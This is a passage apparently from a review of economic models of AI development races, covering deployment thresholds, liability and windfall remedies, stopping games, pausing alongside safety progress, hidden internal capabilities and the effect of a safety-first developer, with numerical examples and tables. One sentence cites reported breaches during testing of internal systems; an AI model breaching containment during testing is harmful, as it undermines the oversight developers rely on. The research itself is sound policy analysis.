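
The model also leaves out most of the benefit of waiting. Safety improves with research time, but Tan compares leading and following at the same moment and with the same probability of safety, so the thresholds don't include the value of another year of research. Tan acknowledges that the thresholds come from this static comparison and leaves the best deployment date to later work.

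### A developer that trusts itself more than its rival

If a developer thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, the expected loss from a disaster no longer cancels out, and it becomes a reason to deploy first rather than a reason for caution. In the same example, suppose the developer believes its system is safe with probability 0.7 and its rival's with probability 0.6. Going first reduces its expected loss from a disaster from 12 to 9. That reduction of 3 exceeds the deployment cost of 1, so the developer would rather go first even if its system earned nothing.

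Tan calls this saving the "saviour premium". It grows with D, so the developer that fears disaster most has the most reason to hurry. If each developer believes it is the safer one, both hurry. Tan argues that a limited accident that serves as a warning could therefore speed up a race, because it would make disaster seem worse without changing the rewards for winning.

As before, the developer must expect its rival to deploy, because the premium measures the benefit of replacing a more dangerous deployment with a less dangerous one. If the rival would otherwise have waited, the developer's deployment adds a new danger.

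### Charging the winner or sharing the prize

Tan proposes two remedies. One is a liability that only the developer that deploys pays, so it doesn't cancel out. When the winner takes everything, a liability of 2D (60 in the example) makes the developer wait as long as a planner who counts the loss to both sides would want.

Nobody could collect such a sum after a global catastrophe, so Tan suggests that developers deposit money before deployment and lose it if they deploy without independent safety certification. But under the formula, a developer pays only if its system turns out to be unsafe, so a penalty for every uncertified deployment could be smaller. If the system has a 30% chance of being unsafe, a guaranteed penalty of 18 would have the same effect as a liability of 60.

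The other remedy is a "windfall clause", a promise to share the profits from AGI with those that didn't build it first. In the example, the follower would have to receive about 47% of the market's value for competition to produce the planner's threshold. The more severe the disaster, the closer the split has to be to equal. Choi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. In their model, a smaller first-mover share also removes the reason to release early.

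### When the developer that is behind goes first

Both models treat the competitors as equals, whereas in *Safety Not Guaranteed* one state can be behind the other. Each state learns over time and can field either the most powerful version of the technology that its knowledge allows or a weaker one that it understands better. The more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning but raises the risk of a disaster for both states. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can use the technology safely.

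In the preliminary 2022 draft of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1. Losing the race lowers a state's payoff by a smaller amount, e, called "enmity" in the draft. A state that risks disaster therefore does so to avoid losing, even though it considers disaster worse.

In a simplified example, a laggard is certain to lose the race if it waits. If it deploys its crude version, it has a 30% chance of winning, a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and a 60% chance of losing anyway. If the harm from a disaster is 1 and the harm from losing is e, the expected harm is e from waiting and 0.1 + 0.6e from deploying. The laggard therefore deploys if e is above 0.25. If the crude version had only a 5% chance of winning, e would have to be above 0.67.

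In the full model, the laggard also deploys when enmity multiplied by the effectiveness of its crude technology exceeds a threshold, under certain conditions on the risks and the speed of learning. A state that is far behind holds off for now because its technology is unlikely to work. The state that deploys despite the risk is one that is capable but frustrated. If it catches up, it becomes more careful, because it can then field an equally effective version more safely and has a better chance of winning without compromising on safety.

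Companies, as well as governments, can have enmity in this sense. Amodei expresses high enmity when he argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Two companies that expected to share a market would have less, unless the one that lost the race was likely to see its existing business collapse.

Making a technology safer can also make disaster more likely. In one example with low enmity, if each use of the most powerful version available to a state has a 17% to 20% chance of causing a disaster, the laggard doesn't use it. Just below 17%, both states use the most powerful version they have at every stage, and the overall probability of disaster jumps. Further safety improvements then lower that probability. Something similar happens in Choi and colleagues' model when a system becomes safe enough for firms to consider releasing it early, but not safe enough to make early release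 a good idea.

The draft's main results also hold when a disaster harms only the state that deployed the technology. Competition for the prize is therefore enough to produce dangerous deployment, though the shared harm that drives Tan's result can make the problem worse.

### Which assumptions produce early release

Each row of the table changes only one assumption of the example with perfect tests and perfectly correlated safety, to show how much that assumption matters. "Either" means that the developers could both wait or both release.

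| Change to the example | k = 0.6 | k = 0.75 | k = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Both wait | Either | Both release |
| The systems' faults are unrelated | Both wait | Both wait | Either |
| The two periods count equally | Both wait | Both wait | Either |
| Competing firms earn 20% less per customer | Both wait | Both wait | Either |
| Each firm pays the full liability even when both release | Both wait | Both wait | One releases |
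| Firms can't withdraw an unsafe system | Both wait | Both wait | Both wait |
| An unsafe release costs both firms 4, whoever made it | Either | Either | Both release |
| There are no tests | One releases | Both release | Both release |

Price competition makes being first less valuable because it reduces the profit available to the firms, but it doesn't always prevent a race to the bottom. When Choi and colleagues add a small fall in profits to their version with imperfect tests, waiting becomes more attractive to each firm, but even more attractive to the two together. The range in which they release against their joint interest can therefore grow.

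How firms share liability also matters. In the original example, two firms that release together each pay half, which suits harm that depends on the number of users. If a single misuse of either system could do all the damage, each firm might have to pay in full. At a share of 0.9, one firm would then still release early, but the other would have no reason to copy it and would wait.

If firms can't withdraw an unsafe system, its harm continues through the second period and they must keep paying for it. This deters early release at every share in the table, but the result depends on firms having to pay. A bankrupt company, or one that expected its rival to cause the same damage anyway, would have less reason to wait.

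Shared harm has the opposite effect. If the rival waits, the gain from going first is unchanged, so the firms could still both wait at shares of 0.6 and 0.75. But if a firm expects its rival to release, it will suffer the damage either way, so it might as well compete for the customers. The firms could therefore also both release, even at a share of 0.6, although each would then expect to lose 0.15 instead of earning 0.70.

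Without tests, early release is no longer a sign of harmful rivalry. A firm with no competitor would release too, because release is its only way to learn and it expects to gain 0.9 over the two periods. If AI developers really must "ship product and learn", as Altman said, removing a competitor would not by itself make them wait. Better tests would give them another way to learn, but a large first-mover share could still lead them to release before seeing the results.

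Nobody in this literature has measured that share for AI. Choi and colleagues argue that it is large, because early users supply data that improves a model, a company with a better model can use it to build the next one faster, and customers find it hard to switch. They also cite work by Hagiu and Wright suggesting that the data advantage is weaker when rivals can get similar data or when more data soon stops helping. In the original example, both firms would wait if the share were 0.65 and release if it were 0.9.

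## When a disaster would end the race for everyone

In Tan's model, a disaster hurts every competitor. Such a disaster might also leave no market for anyone. Every developer would then have a reason to hold back, but a developer that holds back alone loses ground to its rivals and may still suffer a disaster they cause.

In models where a disaster would end the race for everyone, developers know from the start how dangerous the technology is at each stage. They don't experiment to find out, and nobody waits for a breakthrough signal, so these are not bandit models. Economists call the simplest of these models stopping games, because a player decides only when to stop. The danger is a disaster hazard, the yearly rate at which a disaster arrives. A hazard of 0.05 means a chance of about 5% over the next year. Developers know the hazard but not the date of the disaster.

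### Where two firms would stop

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would also pause. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from these remarks and ask why firms that would all rather slow down find it hard to do so.

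In their model, two firms advance their technology at the same fixed speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can't restart. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The hazard depends only on the more advanced technology, called the frontier, and exists only while the frontier is advancing. Once both firms have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from the technology they have built. It is as if the disaster lay at some unknown level of technology, so the only danger comes from reaching a level that neither firm has reached before.

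Suppose one firm has already stopped. If the other stops too, it earns its current profit forever. If it continues for a short interval dt, it raises all its future profits by a proportion m × dt, but it loses everything with probability λ × dt, where λ is the hazard. It should therefore continue as long as m is greater than λ.

For an illustration with invented numbers, let two firms divide a market of fixed size. A firm with technology x, facing a rival with technology y, gets the share

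exp(x) / [exp(x) + exp(y)]

The proportional gain m then equals the rival's share, since the rival's customers are the ones the firm can still win. Let the hazard be 0.05t when the frontier is at t.

A firm whose rival never left the starting point is nearly a monopolist. The rival's share is 1 / [exp(t) + 1], and the firm stops when this falls to 0.05t, at t = 2.13. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the frontier gets at least this far in every equilibrium. They assume that a more advanced rival never weakens a firm's proportional gain from advancing, so the last firm to stop, whose rival is at the starting point or beyond it, goes at least as far as it would against a rival that never moved. The two firms can't both stop earlier, because a firm that expected its rival to stop would do better by carrying on alone for a while.

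Suppose the firms are level and each thinks, at every moment, that its rival is about to stop. Each has half the market, so m stays at 0.5, and the hazard reaches that value at t = 10. The belief is too optimistic, because the rival keeps up and takes back the customers the firm hoped to win. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the frontier never goes beyond this point if each firm sees immediately when the other stops.

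In the example, stopping at the lower bound means an 11% chance of disaster along the way, and stopping at the upper bound means a 92% chance. The bounds are far apart when profits depend heavily on being ahead. They can also be much closer together, as in one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, where better technology lowers a firm's production costs and the bounds are 0.51 and 0.59.

### Why a rival copies a visible stop

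The upper bound depends on what happens after one firm stops. Suppose the frontier is at 10 and one firm has stopped there or earlier. The other firm now gains at most 0.5 by advancing and faces a hazard of at least 0.5, so it stops too.

If both firms are still active at 10, each will stop. A firm that stops knows its rival will see this and stop too, leaving each with half the market and no further danger. If it continues, the best it can hope for is that its rival stays where it is, and even then the extra customers aren't worth the risk. The firms don't need an agreement or a promise, provided that stops are visible and permanent and each knows the other is rational.

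If one firm stops before 10, its rival doesn't stop immediately. For example, if one firm stops at 5, the hazard is only 0.25 and its rival still gains at a rate of 0.5, so the rival continues to 5.9 and ends up with 71% of the market. Because the firm that stops first loses market share, each firm would prefer that the other stop first.

The firms may still stop well before the upper bound. Suppose the firms in the example are so patient that only the final outcome matters to them. In one equilibrium, the first firm stops at 3.2 and the second at 4.5, with a 39% chance of disaster. If they survive, the first has 22% of the market and the second 78%. The first firm accepts this because its expected share, counting a disaster as zero, is 14%, compared with 4% if both raced on to 10. Since the market has a fixed size, both firms would have done better never to start, with half the market each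 and no risk of disaster.

These results change if the danger remains after the firms stop. Suppose the discount rate is 0.1 and each level of technology carries a permanent hazard, which is 0.5 a year at level 10. At that level, a further advance raises profits at a rate of 50%, while the extra hazard lowers the value of those profits at a rate of only 8%, so neither firm stops. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect. A higher hazard always shortens the race if the danger ends when firms stop, but it can lengthen the race if the danger is permanent.

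### When news of a stop arrives late

A company can announce that it has stopped training more powerful models, but its rivals may take a long time to confirm it. Fudenberg and Koh model this lag by letting a firm learn of its rival's stop after a random delay.

In their numerical example, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 50% a year, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 25% a year. The discount rate is 10% a year. The hazard is constant at 1 a year, so a race lasts a year on average before disaster ends it. If stops were visible, both firms would stop immediately, and each would get a payoff worth ten years of its current profit. If both race forever, each gets 1.18 years of profit. A firm that stops while its rival races on regardless gets 0.74 years.

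A firm that stops first is therefore betting that its rival will notice before the disaster. The safe outcome is worth so much more than the race that the firm will take this bet even at poor odds. It prefers to stop if the rival takes less than 15 years on average to notice, although with a 15-year average the rival has only about a 6% chance of noticing in time. With longer average delays, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, alongside others in which both firms stop.

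A less dangerous technology makes faster news necessary. If the hazard were 0.6, the same formula would give a limit of 7 years instead of 15. (The discount rate in this example is lower than one of Fudenberg and Koh's stated conditions requires, but the payoffs used here are all finite.)

When news travels fast enough to rule out an endless race, the firms may still continue for too long. Each would rather stop second, because it gains a lead between its rival's stop and the arrival of the news. With an average delay of one month, stopping second instead of first is worth about half a year's profit. But each month that both continue costs each firm about 0.6 of a year's profit, so holding out for long isn't worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, once news is fast enough, the expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the delay.

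### Three levels of trust

So far, each firm has been sure that its rival would respond rationally. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm may be a "crazy type" that never stops, whatever the danger. A rational firm doesn't know which type its rival is, and it learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped.

In the same example with an average delay of two years, if rational firms are supposed to stop today, a firm could instead keep racing until it has confirmation that its rival has stopped. If the rival is rational, waiting costs the firm 4.5 years' profit because it prolongs the danger to both. If the rival never stops, waiting gains the firm 0.44 years' profit (1.18 instead of 0.74). Stopping today is therefore worthwhile only if the firm believes the probability that its rival is rational is above 8.7%.

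A firm needs more trust in its rival to stop first, without expecting the rival to stop at the same time. With the same delay, the firm gains 2.1 years' profit if the rival is rational and will copy the stop, and loses 0.44 years' profit otherwise. It therefore gains on average only if the probability that the rival is rational and will copy the stop is above 17.4%.

These two probabilities separate three cases.

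| Probability that the rival is rational | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below 8.7% | Both race until disaster in every equilibrium |
| 8.7% to 17.4% | Rational firms may stop at once or may race until disaster |
| Above 17.4% | Rational firms may stop at once, and two of them are unlikely to race forever |

In the last case, Fudenberg and Koh derive a limit on the probability that two rational firms race forever. If each firm has a 50% chance of being rational, the limit is 4.4%.

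The required levels of trust look low because the danger is extreme. A firm that races can expect a disaster within a year, so it gives up little by stopping. At a lower hazard of 0.6, racing is worth more, and every equilibrium ends in disaster unless the probability that a firm is rational is at least 38%.

Faster news can at first make things worse. Suppose a firm thinks there is an 8.3% chance that its rival is rational. With an average delay of three years, waiting for confirmation costs the firm 5.4 years' profit if the rival is rational, which makes the expected cost 0.44 years' profit. This exceeds the expected benefit of waiting, 0.40, so stopping together can be an equilibrium.

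If the delay falls to one year, the firm loses only 3.1 by waiting if the rival is rational, or 0.26 on average. Both the firm and its rival now prefer to wait for confirmation, and since each waits for the other, neither stops.

When news travels even faster, with an average delay below about seven months, stopping first is worth the risk because a firm can expect a rational rival to copy it soon enough. Between about seven months and 2.3 years, however, every equilibrium at this level of trust ends in disaster. An inspection scheme that shortened the delay from three years to one would therefore remove the equilibrium in which both firms stop early.

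### Pausing while safety catches up

A company that pauses can usually start again. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, allow for this by letting each firm change its speed at any time, between 0 (a pause) and 1 (which they call racing). They also add a safety threshold, which represents progress in AI safety research or in society's preparations. The threshold moves at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.

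There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. When the frontier is above the threshold, both firms face a hazard that may increase with the gap. Unlike in *Racing to Ruin*, the danger continues during a pause until the threshold catches up with the frontier.

A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. If both firms race, their profits grow at α - β a year. If both start at the threshold and advance only as fast as it does, their profits grow at only g(α - β) a year, but they avoid the danger.

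Suppose the hazard has the same value λ everywhere above the threshold. With discount rate r, pacing together forever is worth

1 / [r - g(α - β)]

years of current profit, and racing together forever is worth

1 / [r + λ - (α - β)]

Pacing is better when the hazard rate λ exceeds (1 - g)(α - β). For example, if the threshold moves at half the top speed (g = 0.5) and α - β = 0.1, racing adds five percentage points to yearly profit growth, so the firms gain by racing together only if the hazard is below 5% a year.

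When the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", which is the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as it has under the rising hazard.

### When both firms prefer pacing but still race

The comparison shows which outcome the firms would choose together. Whether they reach it depends on α and β separately. Suppose α is 0.3 and β is 0.2, and one firm is ahead of a rival that will always race. The leader can avoid the danger for a while by slowing to the speed of the threshold, but it gives up growth of (1 - g)α, or 15% a year. Its rival doesn't slow down, so the leader still suffers all the damage from the rival's progress. Slowing down is worthwhile only if the hazard is above 15%.

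Fudenberg and Koh look for Markov equilibria, in which each firm's strategy here depends only on the current positions of the two firms and the threshold. The example has the following possible outcomes.

| Effective hazard | Racing everywhere is an equilibrium | Pacing is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Yes | No |
| 5% to 15% | Yes | Yes |
| Above 15% | No | Yes |

With a hazard of 10% and a discount rate of 0.15, pacing together is worth 10 years' profit and racing together is worth 6.7. Both firms would be better off pacing, so pacing together is a possible outcome. But if each expects the other to race, both race.

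Faster safety progress lowers both dividing lines. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.8, they would fall to 2% and 6%. But when the hazard is zero at the threshold and rises steadily beyond it, racing can remain an equilibrium even if the threshold moves almost as fast as the firms can.

### What a leader does

In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind always races to catch up. When two firms are level, they race up to the threshold and then keep pace with it. If they are slightly above it, they pause until it reaches them. If they are too far above it, they race forever. With the numbers above, they pause only if the threshold will reach them within 3.2 years, because a longer wait would expose them to too much hazard without any growth.

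A leader has to decide whether to let its rival catch up. Suppose that it is on the threshold. If it keeps pace, its rival gains on it and cuts into its profits, but once they are level the rival slows down too. In the example, this is worth

5 + 5 exp(-0.2T)

years of the leader's profit, where T is the time the rival takes to catch up. Racing is worth 6.7, so the leader slows down only if the rival will catch up within about 5.5 years. The rival closes the gap at half the top speed, so this means a lead of less than 2.7 years of full-speed development. A leader with a larger lead races, because it would be slowing down alone for too long before its rival joined it.

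Above the upper dividing line, a leader on the threshold keeps pace no matter how large its lead is. When the hazard rises with distance, the leader may also race a little further ahead while the danger is still small, then pause until its rival or the threshold catches up.

Firms could also make their behaviour depend on the past, as in the earlier models where players threaten to stop experimenting. Here, each firm threatens to race forever if the other stops pacing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, as long as the hazard never exceeds the upper dividing line, this threat can sustain permanent pacing exactly when pacing is worth at least as much as racing. In the example, the threat therefore works down to 5%, the same limit as before.

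Fudenberg and Koh find that, if a firm's gain from its own progress is large enough, both firms can earn more by taking turns to develop beyond the threshold than by pacing. The example with a 10% hazard meets this condition. As before, an outcome that is better for both firms may still be more dangerous for the public.

Permanent pacing from a tie is impossible below 5%, because each firm can guarantee itself more by racing. Fudenberg and Koh give a condition under which joint racing is the only equilibrium outcome from a tie, even when firms can use threats. In the example, this condition holds only if the discount rate and the effective hazard add up to more than 130% a year, so it applies only to extremely impatient firms.

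### Hidden capabilities

Rivals see the models that a company deploys, but not always the stronger ones it uses internally. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a fixed delay between developing a capability and deploying it. A firm that is supposed to keep pace can then race in secret. By the time its rival sees the first sign and responds, the firm has a lead that the rival can't erase.

With the same numbers and a hazard of 10%, their formula allows joint pacing if the lag is at most 5.8 years. With a hazard of 6%, the limit falls to one year. At 5%, firms can't sustain pacing with any lag, because pacing is worth no more than racing even when everything is visible. Above 15%, they can sustain pacing however long the lag.

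These limits come from a weaker test than before, which checks only whether a firm would gain by changing its whole plan at the start, not whether it would carry out the plan in every later situation. Joint racing also passes this test at every lag and every hazard, because when two firms start level, neither can reduce the danger by slowing down alone.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten the lag by reporting on internal progress. But in *Racing to Ruin*, faster news can also tempt a firm to wait for proof that its rival has slowed down. The temptation arises because firms in that model doubt each other's rationality, whereas *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* assumes they have no such doubts.

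The hidden-capability model also assumes that an internal system creates no danger until the firm deploys it. Scripps News reported breaches during testing, which suggest that this assumption understates the risk of secret development.

### How much of the speed comes from the prize

Companies may race because they want to be first, or because each bears only part of the danger it creates. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate and measure these reasons. The model uses the scenario from Gan's earlier work on pauses, in which full-speed development takes 18 months and has a 75% probability of ending in catastrophe.

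Each of three labs chooses a fixed share of its computing power to use for making its systems more capable. Another 5% always goes to safety, and the rest goes to serving customers. A lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, and a year's lead multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. A catastrophe at any lab destroys all three labs' future profits.

Gan compares the gain from finishing a month earlier with the danger it adds. V is the cumulative hazard (the total over the whole period) that one more month of delay would remove. If all the labs follow a common rule, they slow down until V equals the discount rate r. The prize doesn't affect their speed, because some lab wins it whatever the common speed is.

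A lab deciding for itself counts only its own share of the danger, V/N, where N is the number of labs. Against this it sets r plus the gain in its chance of winning, which is κ(N - 1)π/N. Here κ measures how much a head start matters, and π is the prize as a fraction of everything the labs stand to gain. Multiplying both sides by N gives the point at which a racing lab stops slowing down:

V = Nr + κ(N - 1)π

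With three labs, r = 0.25% a month, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the right side is about 8.3% a month, including 7.5 percentage points from the prize. A racing lab therefore accepts another month of delay only if that delay removes 33 times as much danger as a common rule would require.

The next table shows what happens when Gan removes one or both reasons for racing. The 37-month figure comes from putting Gan's research share into the formula for the finishing date.

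| Situation | Required V, per month | Computing power for capability research | Months to finish | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the danger it adds, but the prize remains | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Speed doesn't affect the prize, but labs count only a third of the danger they add | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

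If speed no longer affects the prize, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction that a common rule achieves. But if Gan first makes each lab count all the danger it adds, the change to the prize accounts for only 39% of the reduction. The average across the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the two causes strengthen each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger gives three times as much weight to winning.

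If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the prize explains 69% when Gan removes it first and 20% when Gan removes it second. The average is 44%, so the danger that labs impose on one another becomes the larger reason.

More labs make the race faster. Labs would spend 11% of their computing power on capability research if there were two of them, 50% if there were three, and 95%, the model's maximum, if there were four. They would slow to the speed of the common rule if every lab immediately published everything it learned about capabilities. No lab could then get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research because that research would advance every lab's systems. Gan notes that real publication is delayed and incomplete, and that it also helps foreign rivals.

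Requiring labs to devote computing power to safety has a limited effect, because they respond by doing more capability research. If every lab had to use 25% of its computing power for safety, racing labs would raise the share they use for capability research from 50% to 75%. The probability of catastrophe would fall to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also limited capability research. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 in which six companies accepted safety audits but no limit on speed, to do little to slow the race.

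### Questioning the calibration

As with the first-mover share, nobody has measured κ. Gan assumes that racing labs devote half their computing power to capability research, then chooses a κ that would make them want to. At that share, V is 8.3% a month in the scenario, and discounting and the neglected danger can account for only 0.75%. Gan attributes the rest to the prize. If labs actually race because they think the danger is small, or because they fear a foreign government, this method still attributes their speed to the prize.

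The labs' beliefs about the danger make a large difference. If they thought the probability of catastrophe at full speed was 10%, V at the assumed research share would be only 0.63%. They would then want to race at least that fast even without a prize for being first. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are no higher than 10%, although Gan argues that estimates for a full-speed race should be higher than these general ones.

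The speed of the race is also sensitive to κ. Halving κ lowers capability research from 50% to 8% and the probability of catastrophe to 49%. Doubling it raises capability research to 95% and the probability of catastrophe to 81%. The split between the two reasons for racing varies less. When Gan changes one assumption at a time and refits the model, removing the prize first accounts for 69% to 96% of the reduction.

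The common rule in the table is extreme. Labs would spend almost nothing on capability research for nearly six years, while their total computing power doubled every six months and grew about 2,900-fold. Gan assumes that this growth continues whatever the labs do, but investors might not pay for it if progress almost stopped. If the rule could delay the finish by no more than a year, the probability of catastrophe would be 47%, well below 75% but far above 6%.

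Each lab chooses one research share for the whole period, so unlike the firms in both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, it can't slow down when it sees a rival stop. Gan can still calculate what happens if one lab commits to a slower speed from the start and the others adjust. If that lab adopts the share from the common rule, its two rivals reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%.

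Most of that reduction comes from the cautious lab itself. If its rivals didn't react, the probability would still fall to about 61%, because Gan assumes that each lab contributes a third of the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, the danger depends only on the most advanced technology, so if two firms are level, one that slows down removes none of the danger unless the other does too.

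## What a safety-first developer does to its rival

In the races so far, either competitor could release a system, or push ahead with one, whenever doing so raised its own payoff. In this section, one competitor is a safety-first developer, and its rival knows that this developer will wait for the signal or a passed test. The rival is still an ordinary developer that maximizes its own payoff.

No published bandit model seems to include a player that deploys only after the signal. The closest models are games between unequal players who are all free to choose, and simpler races in which a competitor can accept less risk. Finding out what a safety-first developer would do in these models requires fixing its choice and working out the rival's best reply, which most of the papers don't do.

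### Unequal players

In *Strategic experimentation with asymmetric players*, Das, Klein and Schmid (2019) study two players with the same risky option, one of whom learns from it faster. Each sees the other's actions and results. In every Markov equilibrium, experimentation ends at the belief where the faster learner would stop if it were alone, and the faster learner is always the last to experiment. The players therefore produce the same amount of information in every equilibrium, and only the speed differs.

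If the gap in skill is large enough, there is an equilibrium in which each player experiments until its belief falls to a fixed threshold. Equally skilled players, who have to swap roles, can't do this. In one example, the weaker player succeeds 10% less often than the stronger one. Both experiment until the belief falls to 0.49, then the stronger player continues alone to 0.35. Their combined payoff would be highest if the weaker player continued to 0.41 and the stronger one to 0.29.

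When deployment is the only way to learn, a safety-first developer leaves all the experimenting to its rival. If the safety-first developer is the weaker one, total experimentation doesn't change, because the stronger rival still stops at a belief of 0.35. If it is the stronger one, the weaker rival experiments alone and stops at a belief just over 0.4, so some good systems that the stronger developer would have proved safe remain unproven.

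Differences in skill also matter when there is a prize for being first. Das and Klein (2020), in *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?*, find that two firms in a patent race behave like a cartel only if they are equally good at exploiting a new research method. The later model by Das and colleagues, in which the players have unequal safe options, comes closer to describing a cautious company, but even the player with the better safe option experiments if it is optimistic enough.

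### Less pressure to release

A safety-first developer can keep a rival from releasing early if the rival would do so only for fear of being left behind. In Choi and colleagues' two-period model, in the example with perfect tests, a developer facing a first-mover share of 0.75 releases early only if it expects its competitor to, so it waits when that competitor is safety-first.

Each developer then earns 0.70, compared with 0.45 if both had released early. The safety-first developer gains from its own rule, so it doesn't have to be altruistic to adopt it.

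When the first-mover share is above 0.86, the rival releases even if the safety-first developer waits. At a share of 0.9, the rival then earns 0.76 and the safety-first developer earns only 0.14. Their combined payoff is the same as if both had released, but the rule has shifted 0.31 from the safety-first developer to its rival.

The rival may doubt that the safety-first developer will keep to its rule. At a share of 0.75, the rival waits if it thinks the developer is more than 40% likely to wait. At a share of 0.85, that probability has to be above 96%. A fairly weak promise can therefore be enough to make the rival wait when the advantage of being first is modest, but near the dividing line the rival has to be almost certain that the developer will keep to the rule.

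The rival's choice also depends on how good the tests are. With tests that catch 90% of unsafe systems and a share of 0.75, the rival expects a payoff of 0.55 from releasing alone and 0.47 from waiting, so it releases. The tests have to catch about 94% of unsafe systems before the safety-first developer can stop the release.

The safety-first developer can do better by publishing its test results. With tests that catch 85% of unsafe systems, seeing a second result raises the rival's value of waiting from 0.37 to 0.67, as it did when both firms pooled their results. The rival would then wait, since it expects only 0.55 from releasing alone. At a share of 0.9, the rival would still release, because going first is then worth 0.76.

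### A rival that has to experiment for itself

Caution can also have the opposite effect. Suppose tests reveal nothing, so the only way to learn whether the systems are safe is to release one. Let the first-mover share be 0.55, which makes coming second almost as good as coming first, and leave the other numbers unchanged.

If one developer releases, the other prefers to wait. It can expect 0.63 by waiting, because it then enters only if the first system proves safe. Releasing too would bring it 0.45, which is 0.18 less. If neither releases, neither learns anything and both earn nothing, so a developer whose competitor waits can gain 0.27 by releasing.

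Each developer would like the other to release first. Because a safety-first developer never will, its rival must either experiment or earn nothing, so the rival releases.

Without the rule, the two developers might still have found a way to decide who went first, in which case the rule only determines which one does. If they had no way to decide, each would release early with probability 0.6 in equilibrium, so the chance of at least one early release would be 84%. One developer's caution would raise that chance to 100%.

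This example lies outside the published model, because Choi and colleagues assume tests are informative enough to decide whether a waiting firm enters in the second period. But the bandit models produce a similar effect. In the earlier example where two equal developers free-ride on each other, their belief takes 9.4 years to fall from 0.5 to 0.2 if no signal arrives. If one of them drops out for good, the other can no longer wait for its findings, so it works at full effort and its belief reaches 0.2 in 2.8 years.

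The stopping belief is the same either way, so the public spends no more total time exposed to the unproven system. However, most of the exposure comes sooner, and all of it comes from one developer.

The next table brings these cases together. In all of them, the two systems are either both safe or both unsafe.

| Tests and first-mover share | Neither is safety-first | One is safety-first | Safety-first developer earns | Rival earns |
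|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect tests, 0.75 | Both wait or both release | Both wait | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Perfect tests, 0.9 | Both release | Rival releases | 0.14 | 0.76 |
| 90% tests, 0.75 | Both release | Rival releases | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| No useful tests, 0.55 | One releases | Rival releases | 0.63 | 0.27 |

### The same customers, another supplier

In two of these cases, the safety-first rule reduces the number of early releases from two to one. The developer that still releases early then has the whole market to itself. If the harm from an unsafe system grows with the number of users, the rule does not reduce the danger, because people who would have used the safety-first developer's system use its rival's instead.

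The table shows the expected damage from early release, as a percentage of the damage that an unsafe system would do if everyone used it. Each system is safe with probability 0.7 unless the table gives another figure.

| How the damage arises | Both release | Only the rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| It grows with the number of users | 30% | 30% |
| It grows with the number of users, and the rival's system is safe with probability 0.6 | 35% | 40% |
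| One unsafe release does all of it, and the systems have the same faults | 30% | 30% |
| One unsafe release does all of it, and the systems' faults are unrelated | 51% | 30% |

Abstaining does the most good when a single release could cause the whole disaster and the two systems might fail for different reasons. It does harm when the developer that abstains had the safer system, because its customers move to a more dangerous one.

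Some of the safety-first developer's customers may choose to go without rather than use the rival's system. If half of them do, expected damage in the first row falls from 30% to 22.5%. So the effect of abstaining depends partly on how easily users can replace one company's product with another's.

A common objection to pausing alone rests on displacement. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that a company that pauses while others continue could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world any safer. The objection is weaker in Gan's model, where each lab adds its own share of the danger.

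### A new competitor that refuses to deploy

The analysis so far assumes that the safety-first developer replaces an ordinary competitor. A group of worried researchers might instead found a new company, and the added competitor can make an established developer release a system it would otherwise have held back.

The lone developer that was waiting for proof of safety has a belief of 0.8, a gain of 10, a loss of 30, and a signal rate and discount rate of 0.1 each. Waiting is worth 4 to it, and deploying now is worth 2.

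Now a safety-first company enters. It will never deploy before the signal arrives, but afterwards it will take 60% of the market, perhaps because customers trust it. Waiting is then worth only 1.6 to the established developer, 40% of what it was before. Deploying immediately is still worth 2 if it secures the whole market, so the developer deploys, with a 20% chance that the system is unsafe.

The entrant has broken no rule and released nothing. It has caused a dangerous release by making patience less profitable.

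If the entrant also does safety research and shares what it finds, the signal may come sooner. Suppose its research raises the combined signal rate from 0.1 to 0.3. Waiting is then worth

0.8 × 10 × 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) × 0.4 = 2.4

The established developer waits again. If the system is safe, the average time to proof also falls from 10 years to 3.3. The developer goes back to waiting only if the combined rate is above 0.17, so the entrant must add at least two-thirds as much research as there was before.

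| Change to the market | Value of waiting | Value of deploying now | Established developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No entrant | 4 | 2 | Waits |
| Entrant takes 60% and adds no research | 1.6 | 2 | Deploys |
| Entrant takes 60% and raises the signal rate to 0.3 | 2.4 | 2 | Waits |
| Entrant takes 80%, however fast its research | At most 1.6 | 2 | Deploys |
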